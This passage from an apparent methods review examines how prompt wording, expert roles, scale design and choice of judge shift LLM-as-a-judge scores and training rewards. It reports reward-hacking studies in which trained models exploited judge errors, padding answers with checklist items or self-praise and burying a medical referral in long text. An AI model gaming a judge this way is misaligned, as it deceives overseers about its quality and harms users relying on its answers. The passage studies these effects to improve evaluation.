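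| Model | Accuracy with role | Accuracy without | Recall with role | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 76.1% | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.4% | 76.1% | 55.7% | 56.3% |

Here recall is the share of stigmatising conversations that the model detected. With the role line, the standard deviation of recall between runs was 2.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.3 for Qwen3, larger than the differences in the table. If calling the model a competent annotator had any effect in English, it was small.

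The results for Chinese are less clear. Without the role line, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71.7% to 67.7% and Qwen3's from 72.2% to 69.3%. But the higher figures come from a majority vote over 30 runs and the lower ones from an average over ten runs. In English, GPT-4o's accuracy with the same prompt differed by 1.6 points between the two methods, so the change of method could explain part of the drop in Chinese.

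None of these studies compares the personality ratings a model gives when told to be a psychologist, when told to be a layperson, and when given no role. There is therefore less evidence than convention behind the common opening "You are an expert psychologist" as a way to improve these ratings.

### Roles in other tasks

On tasks with known answers, the same role can make one model more accurate and another less accurate. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models a reference solution and had them decide whether answers to maths, science and general knowledge questions were correct. They tested six roles, including strict, lenient, logical and safety-minded evaluators. Each accuracy figure is based on about 65,000 verdicts.

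Adding a role hardly changed the accuracy of the two strongest judges. Qwen3-14B was 89.5% accurate without a role and 89.3% to 89.4% with one, and Phi-4 stayed within 0.4 points of its original 89.6%. But the lenient role lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 86.8% to 76.6%. When Phi-4-mini reasoned before answering, the strict role lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%.

The best evidence for roles comes from Qwen3-4B. When it answered immediately, all six roles improved its accuracy, from 87.6% to between 88.4% and 89.7%. But the strict and lenient roles both helped, and the lenient one helped more. If the gain came from adopting a particular standard, we would expect opposite standards to have opposite effects. Perhaps any extra instruction about evaluating carefully would have helped this model. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead of a role could have tested this.

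The large drops may come from the instructions that accompanied the roles rather than from the roles themselves. The lenient prompt told the judge to give partial credit and forgive errors, although the task was to decide whether an answer was right or wrong. This changes the scoring rule, and a judge that followed it would accept some wrong answers. Researchers testing the effect of a role should leave such instructions out.

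The same problem affects one of the roles in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026), in which six models rated how relevant documents were to a search query. The "evidence verification" role adds a criterion by instructing the judge to penalise unsupported claims. Other roles described a person interested in the query, an expert in its subject or someone with an unrelated background. For a question about whether teachers should notify parents of state testing, the unrelated person was a designer of nightclub interiors.

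The ratings usually stayed close to those from a standard prompt without these roles. Where they differed, the judges mostly became somewhat stricter or more lenient instead of reversing their view of a document. The roles disrupted smaller models' ratings more. These results agree with the pattern in Lin's study, though relevance to a query is easier to check against a text than a personality trait is.

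#### Knowledge and style

Telling a model to be an expert can lower its accuracy on factual tests, which suggests that the role doesn't give it better access to its knowledge. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. The paper also cites an earlier test of 162 roles, by Zheng and colleagues, that found no reliable benefit.

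Expert roles did improve some written answers. On MT-Bench, where a language model scores the answers, long expert descriptions raised scores by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to better format and tone. On one safety test, a detailed "safety monitor" role also raised the refusal rate for attacks from 53.2% to 70.9%.

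*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across 1,140 questions and 38 expert roles. Overall quality changed little. The roles made answers seem more expert and better structured, but less readable and less direct. They worked best for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology.

These benefits carry over poorly to rating. A professional tone may matter to a person who asks for psychological advice, but not when a judge returns only a score. If the judge also writes an explanation, an expert role could make a wrong score look more convincing. The losses on MMLU may not carry over either, because MMLU requires the model to recall facts, while a scoring prompt supplies the text and the rubric. The safety monitor result is more relevant because it shows that a role can change how readily a model refuses a request. A role might similarly change how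 readily a judge calls a text unsafe, although Zhang's expert safety evaluators were, if anything, more lenient than the neutral prompts.

Many of these experiments used small or old models. Zhang used the most capable judge, and the results give no sign that telling a model to be an expert has a large effect by itself.

### A fair test of a role line

A test that compares one expert prompt with a prompt without a role can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of wording. Suppose a judge gives diary entries an average neuroticism score of 2.9 without a role and 2.6 with "You are an expert psychologist". If "You are an expert botanist" also gives 2.6, the lower score evidently isn't due to expertise in psychology.

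A better test gives every role several wordings and uses the same sentence patterns for each. Here are two invented patterns. Within each pattern, the three role sentences have the same number of words:

| Role | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | You are an expert psychologist specialising in personality assessment. | As a senior personality psychologist, you assess people from texts. |
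| Botanist | You are an expert botanist specialising in alpine vegetation. | As a senior alpine botanist, you identify plants from photographs. |
| Layperson | You are an ordinary reader without training in psychology. | As a casual reader, you have never studied any psychology. |
| None | The sentence is left out. | The sentence is left out. |

Every other part of the prompt stays fixed, including whether the role line goes in the system prompt, which holds general instructions, or in the user's message. Hu and colleagues found that this placement changed the effect of a role in some models. The researcher should also check the lengths with the judge's own tokeniser, because texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

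Comparing the botanist prompt with the prompt without a role measures the effect of adding any role sentence. Comparing psychologist with botanist measures the effect of relevant expertise, and comparing psychologist with layperson shows whether the judge responds to the claimed level of training. Running the prompt without a role twice gives the repeat baseline.

For each sentence pattern, the researcher subtracts the botanist's mean score from the psychologist's. If *m* patterns give differences with an average of d̄ and a standard deviation of s, then:

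effect of relevant expertise = d̄, with a standard error of s / √m

The number of patterns matters because a single phrase can itself affect the scores. The differences between expert and neutral prompts in Zhang's six pairs had a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. With that much variation, estimating the average difference to within one point would take about 14 pairs. Scoring thousands more texts with the same few prompts would not make up for having too few pairs.

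The researcher should make the same comparison for the spread of scores and the correlation with human ratings. Having both psychologists and laypeople rate the texts would be especially useful. If the psychologist role improves the judge's expertise, the judge's scores should move towards the psychologists' ratings where the two groups disagree. If the scores of all texts merely fall by a similar amount, the role has made the judge stricter.

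A role line may also affect scores more when the rubric uses bare labels such as "low" and "high", because these define the judge's standard less fully than detailed anchors do. Running the whole test once with bare labels and once with observable anchors would show whether the role line still has any effect when the rubric is clear.

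## What shifted scores do to rankings and training rewards

Changing a scoring prompt can shift every score by the same amount or shift some scores more than others. Suppose a judge scores three answers to the same question, A, B and C, and the pass mark is 3.5. One rewording lowers every score by 0.5. Another lowers A's score by 0.4, leaves B's unchanged and raises C's by 0.4.

| Prompt | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average | Passes |
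|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.63 | 2 of 3 |
| Constant shift | 3.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 3.13 | 1 of 3 |
| Text-dependent shift | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 3.63 | 2 of 3 |

The constant shift changes the average and the pass rate, but A is still the best answer. With the text-dependent shift, B becomes the best answer even though the average and the pass rate stay the same.

A constant shift preserves the ranking only if every text is scored with the same prompt. If one company scores its model with a strict prompt and another uses a lenient one, the shift can reverse the order of the two models. Even with a single prompt, a shift can create ties at the ends of the scale. If a lenient wording adds one point to each score on a scale that stops at 5, answers that would have scored 4 and 5 both get a 5.

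### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, a model writes several answers to a question and a judge picks the one with the highest score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this with two small models on medical and science questions. On a 100-point scale, the selected answer scored an average of 7.8 points higher than a single answer when the judge chose from 4 answers, and 17.2 points higher when it chose from 40. The grader that measured these gains used the same rubrics as the judge, so some of the gains may not reflect better answers.

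Xu and colleagues also measured how often the order of the score levels changes which answer ranks first. For each prompt, they ranked four candidate answers twice, once by average score over ten different orders of the levels and once by average score over ten runs with the ordinary order. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the collection, with a mean of 27% across the 18 combinations.

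Some of these changes probably come from ties. The judges ran at temperature 0, so ten runs with the ordinary order gave nearly the same whole number each time. Suppose four answers get 4, 4, 3 and 2, and the tie is broken in favour of the first. Averaging over ten orders might then give the first two answers 3.9 and 4.1, making the second the winner. This counts as a changed winner, although the two answers scored the same in the ordinary order. If ties for first place between two answers are broken arbitrarily, the winner will differ about half the time, so ties on 40% of prompts would be enough to produce a figure of 20%. The paper doesn't report how many ties there were or how they were broken.

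Differences between the judges also suggest that a preference for certain positions isn't the main cause. GPT-OSS-120B had the weakest preference of the six judges and Gemma-3-27B the strongest, yet the winner changed more often for GPT-OSS-120B (32% of prompts on average) than for Gemma-3-27B (25%).

Variation between reruns is probably a small part of the total, because repeated runs at temperature 0 differed so little. But the study has no baseline for how often two equally good sets of runs would pick different winners. Xu and colleagues could get one by comparing the winners under the balanced orders with those under the ten random orders they also tested. Both sets of average scores have few exact ties, and any disagreement between them would come mostly from nearly equal answers, where a changed winner does little harm. It would therefore also help to know how much worse the new winners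 were according to human raters.

### The advantage calculation

Scores can also determine what a model learns. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) introduced a framework in which a judge's rubric scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model in training writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer, which *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives as:

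advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a new prompt changes every reward *r* to a·r + b, where *a* is positive. The group mean *m* becomes a·m + b and the standard deviation *s* becomes a·s. The advantage is then:

(a·r + b − a·m − b) / (a·s) = (r − m) / s

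Both the constant shift *b* and the stretch *a* cancel. These are the advantages for the three answers at the start of this section:

| Prompt | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.44 | −1.38 |
| Every score lowered by 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.44 | −1.38 |
| Every score doubled | 0.94 | 0.44 | −1.38 |
| Text-dependent shift | 0.54 | 0.86 | −1.40 |

A judge that is too strict with every answer by the same amount therefore does no harm here, but if it is too generous to certain kinds of answers, the model learns to write more of them.

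A change in the spread of the judge's scores cancels out only if the judge's score is the whole reward. In the experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), very long answers lost up to 0.5 from their reward. If a new wording halved the differences between the judge's scores, this length penalty would count twice as much relative to those differences. Rounding can also give every answer in a group the same score, in which case every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

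### Thresholds and weighted sums

Constant shifts do affect training when the reward depends on a threshold. Suppose the reward is 1 for an answer that scores at least 3.5 and 0 otherwise. With the original prompt, the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 1 and 0, and B's advantage is 0.71. After the constant shift of −0.5, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and B's advantage is −0.71, so training now discourages B instead of encouraging it. With a shift of −1, no answer would pass, and the model would learn nothing from these answers.

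Every yes-or-no criterion has a threshold, so slightly more lenient wording changes "no" to "yes" only for answers near it. The effect on the reward therefore depends on the answer being scored. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes converting three-level verdicts into two levels because judges agreed less often on "partially satisfied". This removes an unreliable category, but a small change in a borderline verdict can then move the reward from 0 to 1.

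With a weighted sum of criteria, a constant shift still cancels but a stretch may not. If a new wording stretches and shifts only the second of two criteria, the reward becomes:

w₁x₁ + w₂(a·x₂ + b) = w₁x₁ + (a·w₂)x₂ + w₂b

The last term is the same for every answer, so it drops out of the advantage, but the second criterion's weight changes from w₂ to a·w₂. Suppose correctness and completeness count equally. One answer scores 5 and 2, for an average of 3.5, and another scores 3 and 3.6, for an average of 3.3. If a new wording doubles each completeness score's distance from 3, the completeness scores become 1 and 4.2 and the averages become 3.0 and 3.6. The second answer now ranks higher, although the order on each criterion is unchanged.

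### What training does with a judge's errors

A scoring error that affects few texts usually has little influence on the results, but training can make it matter much more because the model learns to write the kind of text that triggers it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by adding a known error to a judge. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and raised the reward by 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise.

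In six of eight settings, the reward with the bonus kept rising while the judge's score without it stalled or fell. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. In the other two settings, the model never exploited the bonus, which the researchers attribute to how rare the features were. The advantage formula supports this explanation, because a bonus that no answer in a group receives can't affect the advantages.

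Real judges make such errors on their own. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, using the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured what share a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

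The wording of the criteria contributed to these errors. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. This is a reason to split such criteria, but splitting creates more items to add up, which can cause a different problem.

### The same criteria, scored in different ways

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the best evidence on that problem because it kept the wording of the criteria fixed and changed how the judge applied them. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with three runs for each version, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, much like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral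 clearly.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score from 1 to 10 for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

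Training with the weighted sum improved coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The model's answers also became about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was that verbose text must not bury the referral.

The researchers had found a likely cause before any training. When they edited the untrained model's answers to name a checklist item without discussing it, the weighted sum rose by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. With a weighted sum, a model can make up for a missing decision by mentioning many minor things. When the same criteria had to be met in groups, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3 points.

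The holistic score recovered about 11 of the 28 points lost in appropriateness, slightly more than the groups did. Every trained version in the table still did worse than the untrained model, so a better way of combining the criteria reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. The results also depend on the task. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11 points for science and 7 for dialogue but rose by 16 for writing.

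These groups resemble the compound criteria that GPT-4o-mini often credited when a response met only part of the requirement, so they may work less well with a weak judge.

### Finer and coarser scales

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models using judges that either marked each criterion true or false or scored it from 0 to 10. The models trained on 0-to-10 scores did better in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Most differences were small. On HealthBench, for instance, the stronger of the two models scored 0.269 when trained on 0-to-10 scores and 0.261 when trained on true-or-false answers.

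The finer scale helped by reducing the number of tied rewards, so more groups of answers provided a training signal. It didn't make GPT-OSS-20B's judgments more accurate.

The order of the explanation and the score may also have contributed. In the printed prompts, the true-or-false version asks for an explanation before the verdict, while the rating version lists the score first. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that putting the true-or-false verdict first usually produced better models. Models trained on the 0-to-10 scale still did better than these verdict-first models in seven of eight cases with GPT-OSS-20B, but did worse in all eight with the weaker judge.

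Asking for all the verdicts in one reply was more clearly harmful. With the weaker judge on science questions, it raised the share of groups with identical rewards from 5% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 34% for the other. Across all settings, models trained this way did better than those trained with separate calls in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether finer scales help. In *CoRPO* (2025), replacing a 0-to-10 scale with four scores (−2, −1, 1 and 2) raised the average result over 16 attempts from 0.37 to 0.56. The new scale also had negative scores and no midpoint, so the number of levels may not be the cause. By contrast, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that training on toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 with five levels, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two.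 This study used DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers instead of calculating advantages.

The way scores are read from a judge can also affect training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with two judges and ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. The model scored 0.295 on HealthBench when the reward came from whole-number scores and 0.364 when it came from expected scores weighted toward the more confident judge. But the whole-number version used a ten-level scale and the other a five-level scale, so the readout may not explain the whole difference.

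Differences between training runs make such results hard to interpret. When Liu and colleagues changed how much disagreement they tolerated, the share of ignored answers fell from 5% to 2% and the model's score fell from 0.330 to 0.273. That drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst of five judges applying the same rubric (0.339 and 0.296). Such a small change in the share of ignored answers seems unlikely to have lowered the score that much, so chance may have played a large part.

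### Training with a reworded rubric

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closest to testing rewording alone. For science questions, the researchers restated each criterion one by one in a new style and kept the weights and the weighted sum. The rewording raised the trained model's appropriateness by at most 3.2 points. The new style was modelled on descriptions of what makes an answer succeed or fail, so it may also have changed what some criteria required.

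*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls the role of rubrics as natural-language texts "underexplored". Zhang and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions rather than the criteria, adding a sentence that made the judge stricter or more permissive about indirect evidence. They tested only whether its verdicts changed and didn't train any models with the altered prompts.

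We can therefore still only infer how a paraphrase with exactly the same meaning affects training. The advantage formula implies that a paraphrase that shifts all scores equally has no effect, unless the reward includes a threshold or some scores reach the end of the scale. If a paraphrase favours certain answers even slightly, training could amplify the difference, as it did with the bonus for self-praise. But the effect could also be too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

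A quick first test would be to score the same groups of answers with both wordings and compare the advantages. If the advantages differ no more between the wordings than between two runs of the original prompt, the wordings will probably have similar effects at the start of training. This could change later, because the model will begin to write answers that weren't in the test. A full experiment would involve training several models with each wording and having human raters compare their answers.

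## Measuring how much of a score comes from the prompt

Anyone who uses a judge needs to know how different the scores would have been with another reasonable prompt. A researcher can estimate this by scoring the same texts with several equivalent prompts and splitting the variation in the scores by source. Published results can't be used to estimate it because prompt effects vary so much between judges, texts and constructs.

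### Designing the experiment

1. Fix the construct, the rubric and the scale.
2. Write a family of prompts that should all be equivalent.
3. Have people check that they are.
4. Change one element at a time, or cross the elements by testing every combination.
5. Score the same texts with every prompt.
6. Run each prompt more than once to measure ordinary variation.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) recommends using six to ten prompts that differ only in features irrelevant to the construct, such as the role line, the order of the level descriptions or the output format. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) is stricter and also keeps the answer format and the amount of reasoning fixed. The stricter rule is safer, because a new format can stop a program from reading the answers correctly. But the prompts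 shouldn't be near copies of each other, because that would make the judge look more consistent than it is.

Changing one element of the prompt at a time, as in the minimal pairs of rating scales, requires few prompts. Testing every combination of elements requires more, but it also shows whether the effect of one element depends on the others.

### Checking that the prompts are equivalent

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a language model reword each judge prompt in four ways. Three annotators rated how far each pair of prompts required the same evaluation task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. As a human baseline, ten other people scored 650 items using the reworded prompts as instructions.

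Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (similar to Cohen's kappa but for more than two raters), was 0.80 for people working from different wordings and 0.89 for models that ran an identical prompt five times. For models across the different wordings, it averaged only 0.40, though the paper's text also gives a figure of 0.24.

Some of this drop may reflect real differences in meaning. In one original prompt, the model judges whether a chatbot's response is "understandable", and in a rewording it judges whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy response could meet the first standard but not the second. An average equivalence rating of 76 is compatible with such cases. Some of these prompts would probably have failed the check that Weng and colleagues used for safety policies, which required three people to agree on six separate points.

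Automatic similarity scores are too coarse to predict which prompts will produce the same ratings. A standard program gave nearly all the prompt pairs a similarity of 0.92 to 0.95, and these scores barely correlated (−0.11) with whether a judge gave the same ratings under both prompts.

### Why identical prompts need repeating

Any measure of prompt effects has to allow for chance differences between identical runs, as the excess flip rate and the floor agreement in earlier sections do. Otherwise the measured effect is too large, especially when each prompt has only a few runs.

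Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, calculated how large this error is. They measured how much the probabilities of a judge's verdicts vary between prompts, and showed each pair of answers in both orders. Estimating these probabilities from a few runs inflates the prompt effect by:

inflation = (K − 1) / (2KR) · d

*K* is the number of prompts, *R* is the number of runs per prompt and order, and *d* is the probability that two identical runs disagree. As a check, the researchers labelled identical prompts as different. With two runs each, the uncorrected prompt effect was 0.041, although the true effect was zero. The corrected estimate was −0.005.

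The correction can reverse a comparison between judges. Before the correction, a Qwen model seemed more sensitive to wording than a Gemma model (0.025 against 0.019). After it, the Qwen model seemed less sensitive (0.005 against 0.018), because much of its apparent sensitivity was variation between runs.

Lowering the temperature makes identical runs agree more, but it can also increase the prompt's effect on scores. When Feng and colleagues reduced it from 1 to 0, Qwen's disagreement between identical runs fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but its corrected prompt effect rose from 0.011 to 0.054. If one prompt gives "A" a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.45, they produce similar mixes of verdicts at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the first always produces "A" and the second always produces "B".

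Yagubyan also compared two equivalent prompts, running each one 20 times on each of ten questions. The majority verdict was the same on eight questions for one judge and seven for the other. Chance could explain some of the mismatches, since two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt can also produce different majorities when the answers are closely matched.

### Splitting the variance

Generalizability theory, which the American psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how well scores from one set of conditions would hold under others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. With one judge, it treats each score as the overall average plus four effects. The variances in this table are invented:

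| Source of variance | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Text, σ²(t) | Some texts score higher than others across all prompts | 0.50 |
| Prompt, σ²(p) | Some prompts are stricter with every text | 0.05 |
| Text-by-prompt, σ²(tp) | Prompts favour different texts | 0.15 |
| Residual, σ²(e) | Identical runs differ | 0.05 |

The constant shift in the previous section would appear in the prompt variance, and the text-dependent shift in the text-by-prompt variance. Only the second can change the order of the texts. The theory therefore has one coefficient for relative decisions, such as choosing the ten most anxious writers, and another for absolute decisions, such as contacting everyone with a score of 4 or more:

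relative coefficient = σ²(t) / [σ²(t) + σ²(tp)/n + σ²(e)/(n·r)]

absolute coefficient = σ²(t) / [σ²(t) + σ²(p)/n + σ²(tp)/n + σ²(e)/(n·r)]

Here *n* is the number of prompts whose scores the researcher averages, and *r* is the number of runs of each. With one prompt and one run, the relative coefficient is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.71. The absolute coefficient also counts the prompt variance as error, so it is 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67. The same variances show what other designs would achieve:

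| Design | Calls per text | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| One prompt, five runs | 5 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Five prompts, one run each | 5 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Running one prompt five times takes as many model calls as running five prompts once each, but it helps far less because repetition reduces only the residual. A repeatability test would not reveal this problem, because two runs of the same prompt share its bias for or against particular texts. The correlation between their scores would look excellent, at (0.50 + 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.93.

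To estimate the variances, the researcher runs an analysis of variance on the scores. Standard software reports a mean square (MS) for each source, which is its sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom. If *N* texts, *n* prompts and *r* runs form a complete design, then:

σ²(e) = MS(e)

σ²(tp) = [MS(tp) − MS(e)] / r

σ²(p) = [MS(p) − MS(tp)] / (N·r)

σ²(t) = [MS(t) − MS(tp)] / (n·r)

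With only one run per prompt, the researcher cannot separate the text-by-prompt variance from the residual. They can still predict the benefit of more prompts, but not of more runs.

#### Adding judges

The same method can also measure how much the choice of judge affects scores. Kishore simulated three models rating 120 learners' requests, with four prompts and five runs. Repeated runs of a single model and prompt agreed at about 0.93, but the relative coefficient for one run was only 0.74. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they illustrate the method rather than the behaviour of real judges.

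In real data, the choice of judge often affects scores more than the prompt wording does. Messing analysed safety verdicts on 141 chatbot responses and found that the judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, prompt wording alone for less than 0.5%, and the interaction between prompt and judge for 12.4%. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with 8.7% of the variance in scores due to the judge, 1.2% to the prompting strategy and 5.6% to their interaction. A prompt that makes one judge stricter can make another more lenient, so a prompt can have a small average effect across judges but a large effect on one of them.

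If a researcher wants scores that any capable model would give, disagreement between judges counts as error. If the claim concerns only the average of three named models, their lasting preferences count as part of the score instead. In Kishore's simulation, switching from the first claim to the second, with nothing else changed, raises the relative coefficient for four prompts and three models from 0.93 to 0.98.

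The coefficients also apply only to the conditions in the experiment. Alghamdi and Alghizzi (2026) point out in *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* that a new model version or new settings can change the range of scores a researcher is generalising about. Updating the judge is therefore a reason to estimate the variances again.

A high coefficient doesn't establish validity. Kishore simulated model and human raters, and gave only the models a preference for long texts. This preference increased the text variance, which inflated the coefficients, and the averaged model scores still correlated at 0.88 with the human average. Kishore detected the preference only by comparing the gap between model and human scores with the length of each text.

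### Rasch models for judges and prompts

Generalizability theory describes a whole set of prompts, but it doesn't identify which prompt is unusually strict. A many-facet Rasch model does. In this name, a "facet" is any part of the rating process, such as the judge or the prompt, rather than a component of a trait. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses such a model for ratings of summaries on several criteria. With prompts in place of criteria, it becomes:

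log [P(level c + 1) / P(level c)] = text − judge severity − prompt severity − threshold(c)

All the quantities on the right are in logits, the units of log odds. If a text is at 1.0, the judge's severity is 0.5, and the prompt severity and threshold are 0, the log odds of the higher level are 0.5. The odds are then e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, so when the choice is between these two levels, the judge chooses the higher one 62% of the time. A judge one logit stricter would choose it 38% of the time. Once the severities are known, a program can adjust the scores for them.

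The thresholds show whether the judge uses the score levels in order. If the threshold between 3 and 4 lies below the one between 2 and 3, then 3 is never the most likely score for any text. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the method to ratings of hate speech, treats the order of the thresholds as a test of whether the levels work properly.

#### Ratings of ethical persuasion

In *Using large language models to evaluate ethical persuasion text*, Barney, Wind and Krishna (2026) had three older models rate speeches and machine-written texts from 1 to 10 on how ethical their persuasion was. The final analysis covered 415 texts and 288 prompts. GPT-3.5 was the strictest, with a severity of 0.53 logits, and WizardLM was the most lenient, at −0.64. Given the same text and prompt, WizardLM's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring levels were about 3.2 times those of GPT-3.5.

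The ten-level scale has nine thresholds between levels, and on average 3.75 of the eight neighbouring pairs of thresholds were in the wrong order for each prompt. The researchers merged the levels into four: 1–2, 3–5, 6–7 and 8–10. Unclear anchors may have contributed to the disorder. In one printed prompt, level 4 requires "four or more" words such as "we" and "our", and level 5 requires "at least five", so a text with five of these words fits both.

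The prompts' severities spanned 2.73 logits, more than twice the range for the judges. This range doesn't measure sensitivity to wording, because the prompts were for different tasks, such as counting first-person plural pronouns, rating wisdom, and rating how well a text suited its historical setting.

The Rasch model assumes that a strict prompt is equally strict, in logits, with every text. Text-by-prompt effects violate this assumption and show up as poor fit. Barney and colleagues removed the worst-fitting texts and prompts, so the good fit they report for the remaining data partly reflects that selection. Good fit also doesn't show that the ratings are sensible. The fit checks flagged two of three gibberish texts, but the third passed with ratings that suggested it wasn't deceptive.

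### AI raters in diabetes treatment

*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) reports a large factorial experiment that crossed the elements. Four open models recommended treatment for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. Each model wrote one recommendation from the case description alone and another with reference documents. The same four models then judged all the recommendations on seven questions, such as whether the dose was right.

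The researchers crossed the following parts of the judging process:

- **Judge:** four models.
- **Strictness:** a lenient, moderate or strict instruction.
- **Reasoning:** a direct score, step-by-step reasoning, or a method that compares several lines of reasoning.
- **Order:** three arrangements of the sections of the prompt.
- **Protocol:** scoring with or without a rubric written for the individual patient.

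Running every combination three times produced 82,944 rating sessions. Overall, recommendations written with reference documents scored 13.60 points higher out of 100, and Gemma-4 gave scores 12.97 points higher than Qwen-3.5 did. The strict instruction lowered scores by only 2.15 points compared with the lenient one, and the type of reasoning made almost no difference.

These figures closely match the separate results for scoring without the patient's rubric, so they probably describe that protocol rather than an average of both. With the rubric, the pattern is different. The ranges below cover the seven questions in the first two rows and the four judges in the third:

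| Difference in score | Without patient rubric | With patient rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Reference documents minus none | 10.3 to 16.9 | 20.5 to 72.2 |
| Gemma-4 minus Qwen-3.5 as judge | 11.5 to 14.7 | −7.1 to 1.1 |
| Lenient minus strict instruction | 1.3 to 3.5 | 4.2 to 8.2 |

The protocol had the largest effect on some questions. Average scores were 7.69 to 49.64 points lower with the patient's rubric, and more spread out. The largest drop was for cost-effectiveness, which depended on South Korean insurance rules that a judge may not know unless the rubric states them.

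Baek and colleagues conclude that the rubric helps judges tell better recommendations from worse ones. That is plausible, but the two protocols also differed in format. With the rubric, the judge scored each required element 0, 1 or 2, and a program calculated the total. Without it, the judge gave a single score from 0 to 100, guided by general descriptions of the score bands. The study therefore can't separate the effect of patient-specific criteria from the effect of adding up small decisions. Giving a judge the patient's rubric but asking for one overall score would help separate them.

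It's also unclear whether the wider gaps are more accurate, because no doctors scored the recommendations. The paper attributes the widening to overlap between the rubric and what the models wrote when given the reference documents. A judge that mainly checked for matching items would produce the same pattern.

Even the repeat baseline depended on the protocol. The standard deviation between runs stayed near 3 points for Gemma-4, but Nemotron's rose from 5.69 without the rubric to 12.64 with it.

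### Intervals that leave out the prompt

The usual confidence interval for an average score reflects only the choice of texts. Suppose a researcher scores *N* texts once each with a single prompt. If the conclusion should hold for equivalent prompts too, the variance of the average is:

σ²(p) + [σ²(t) + σ²(tp) + σ²(e)] / N

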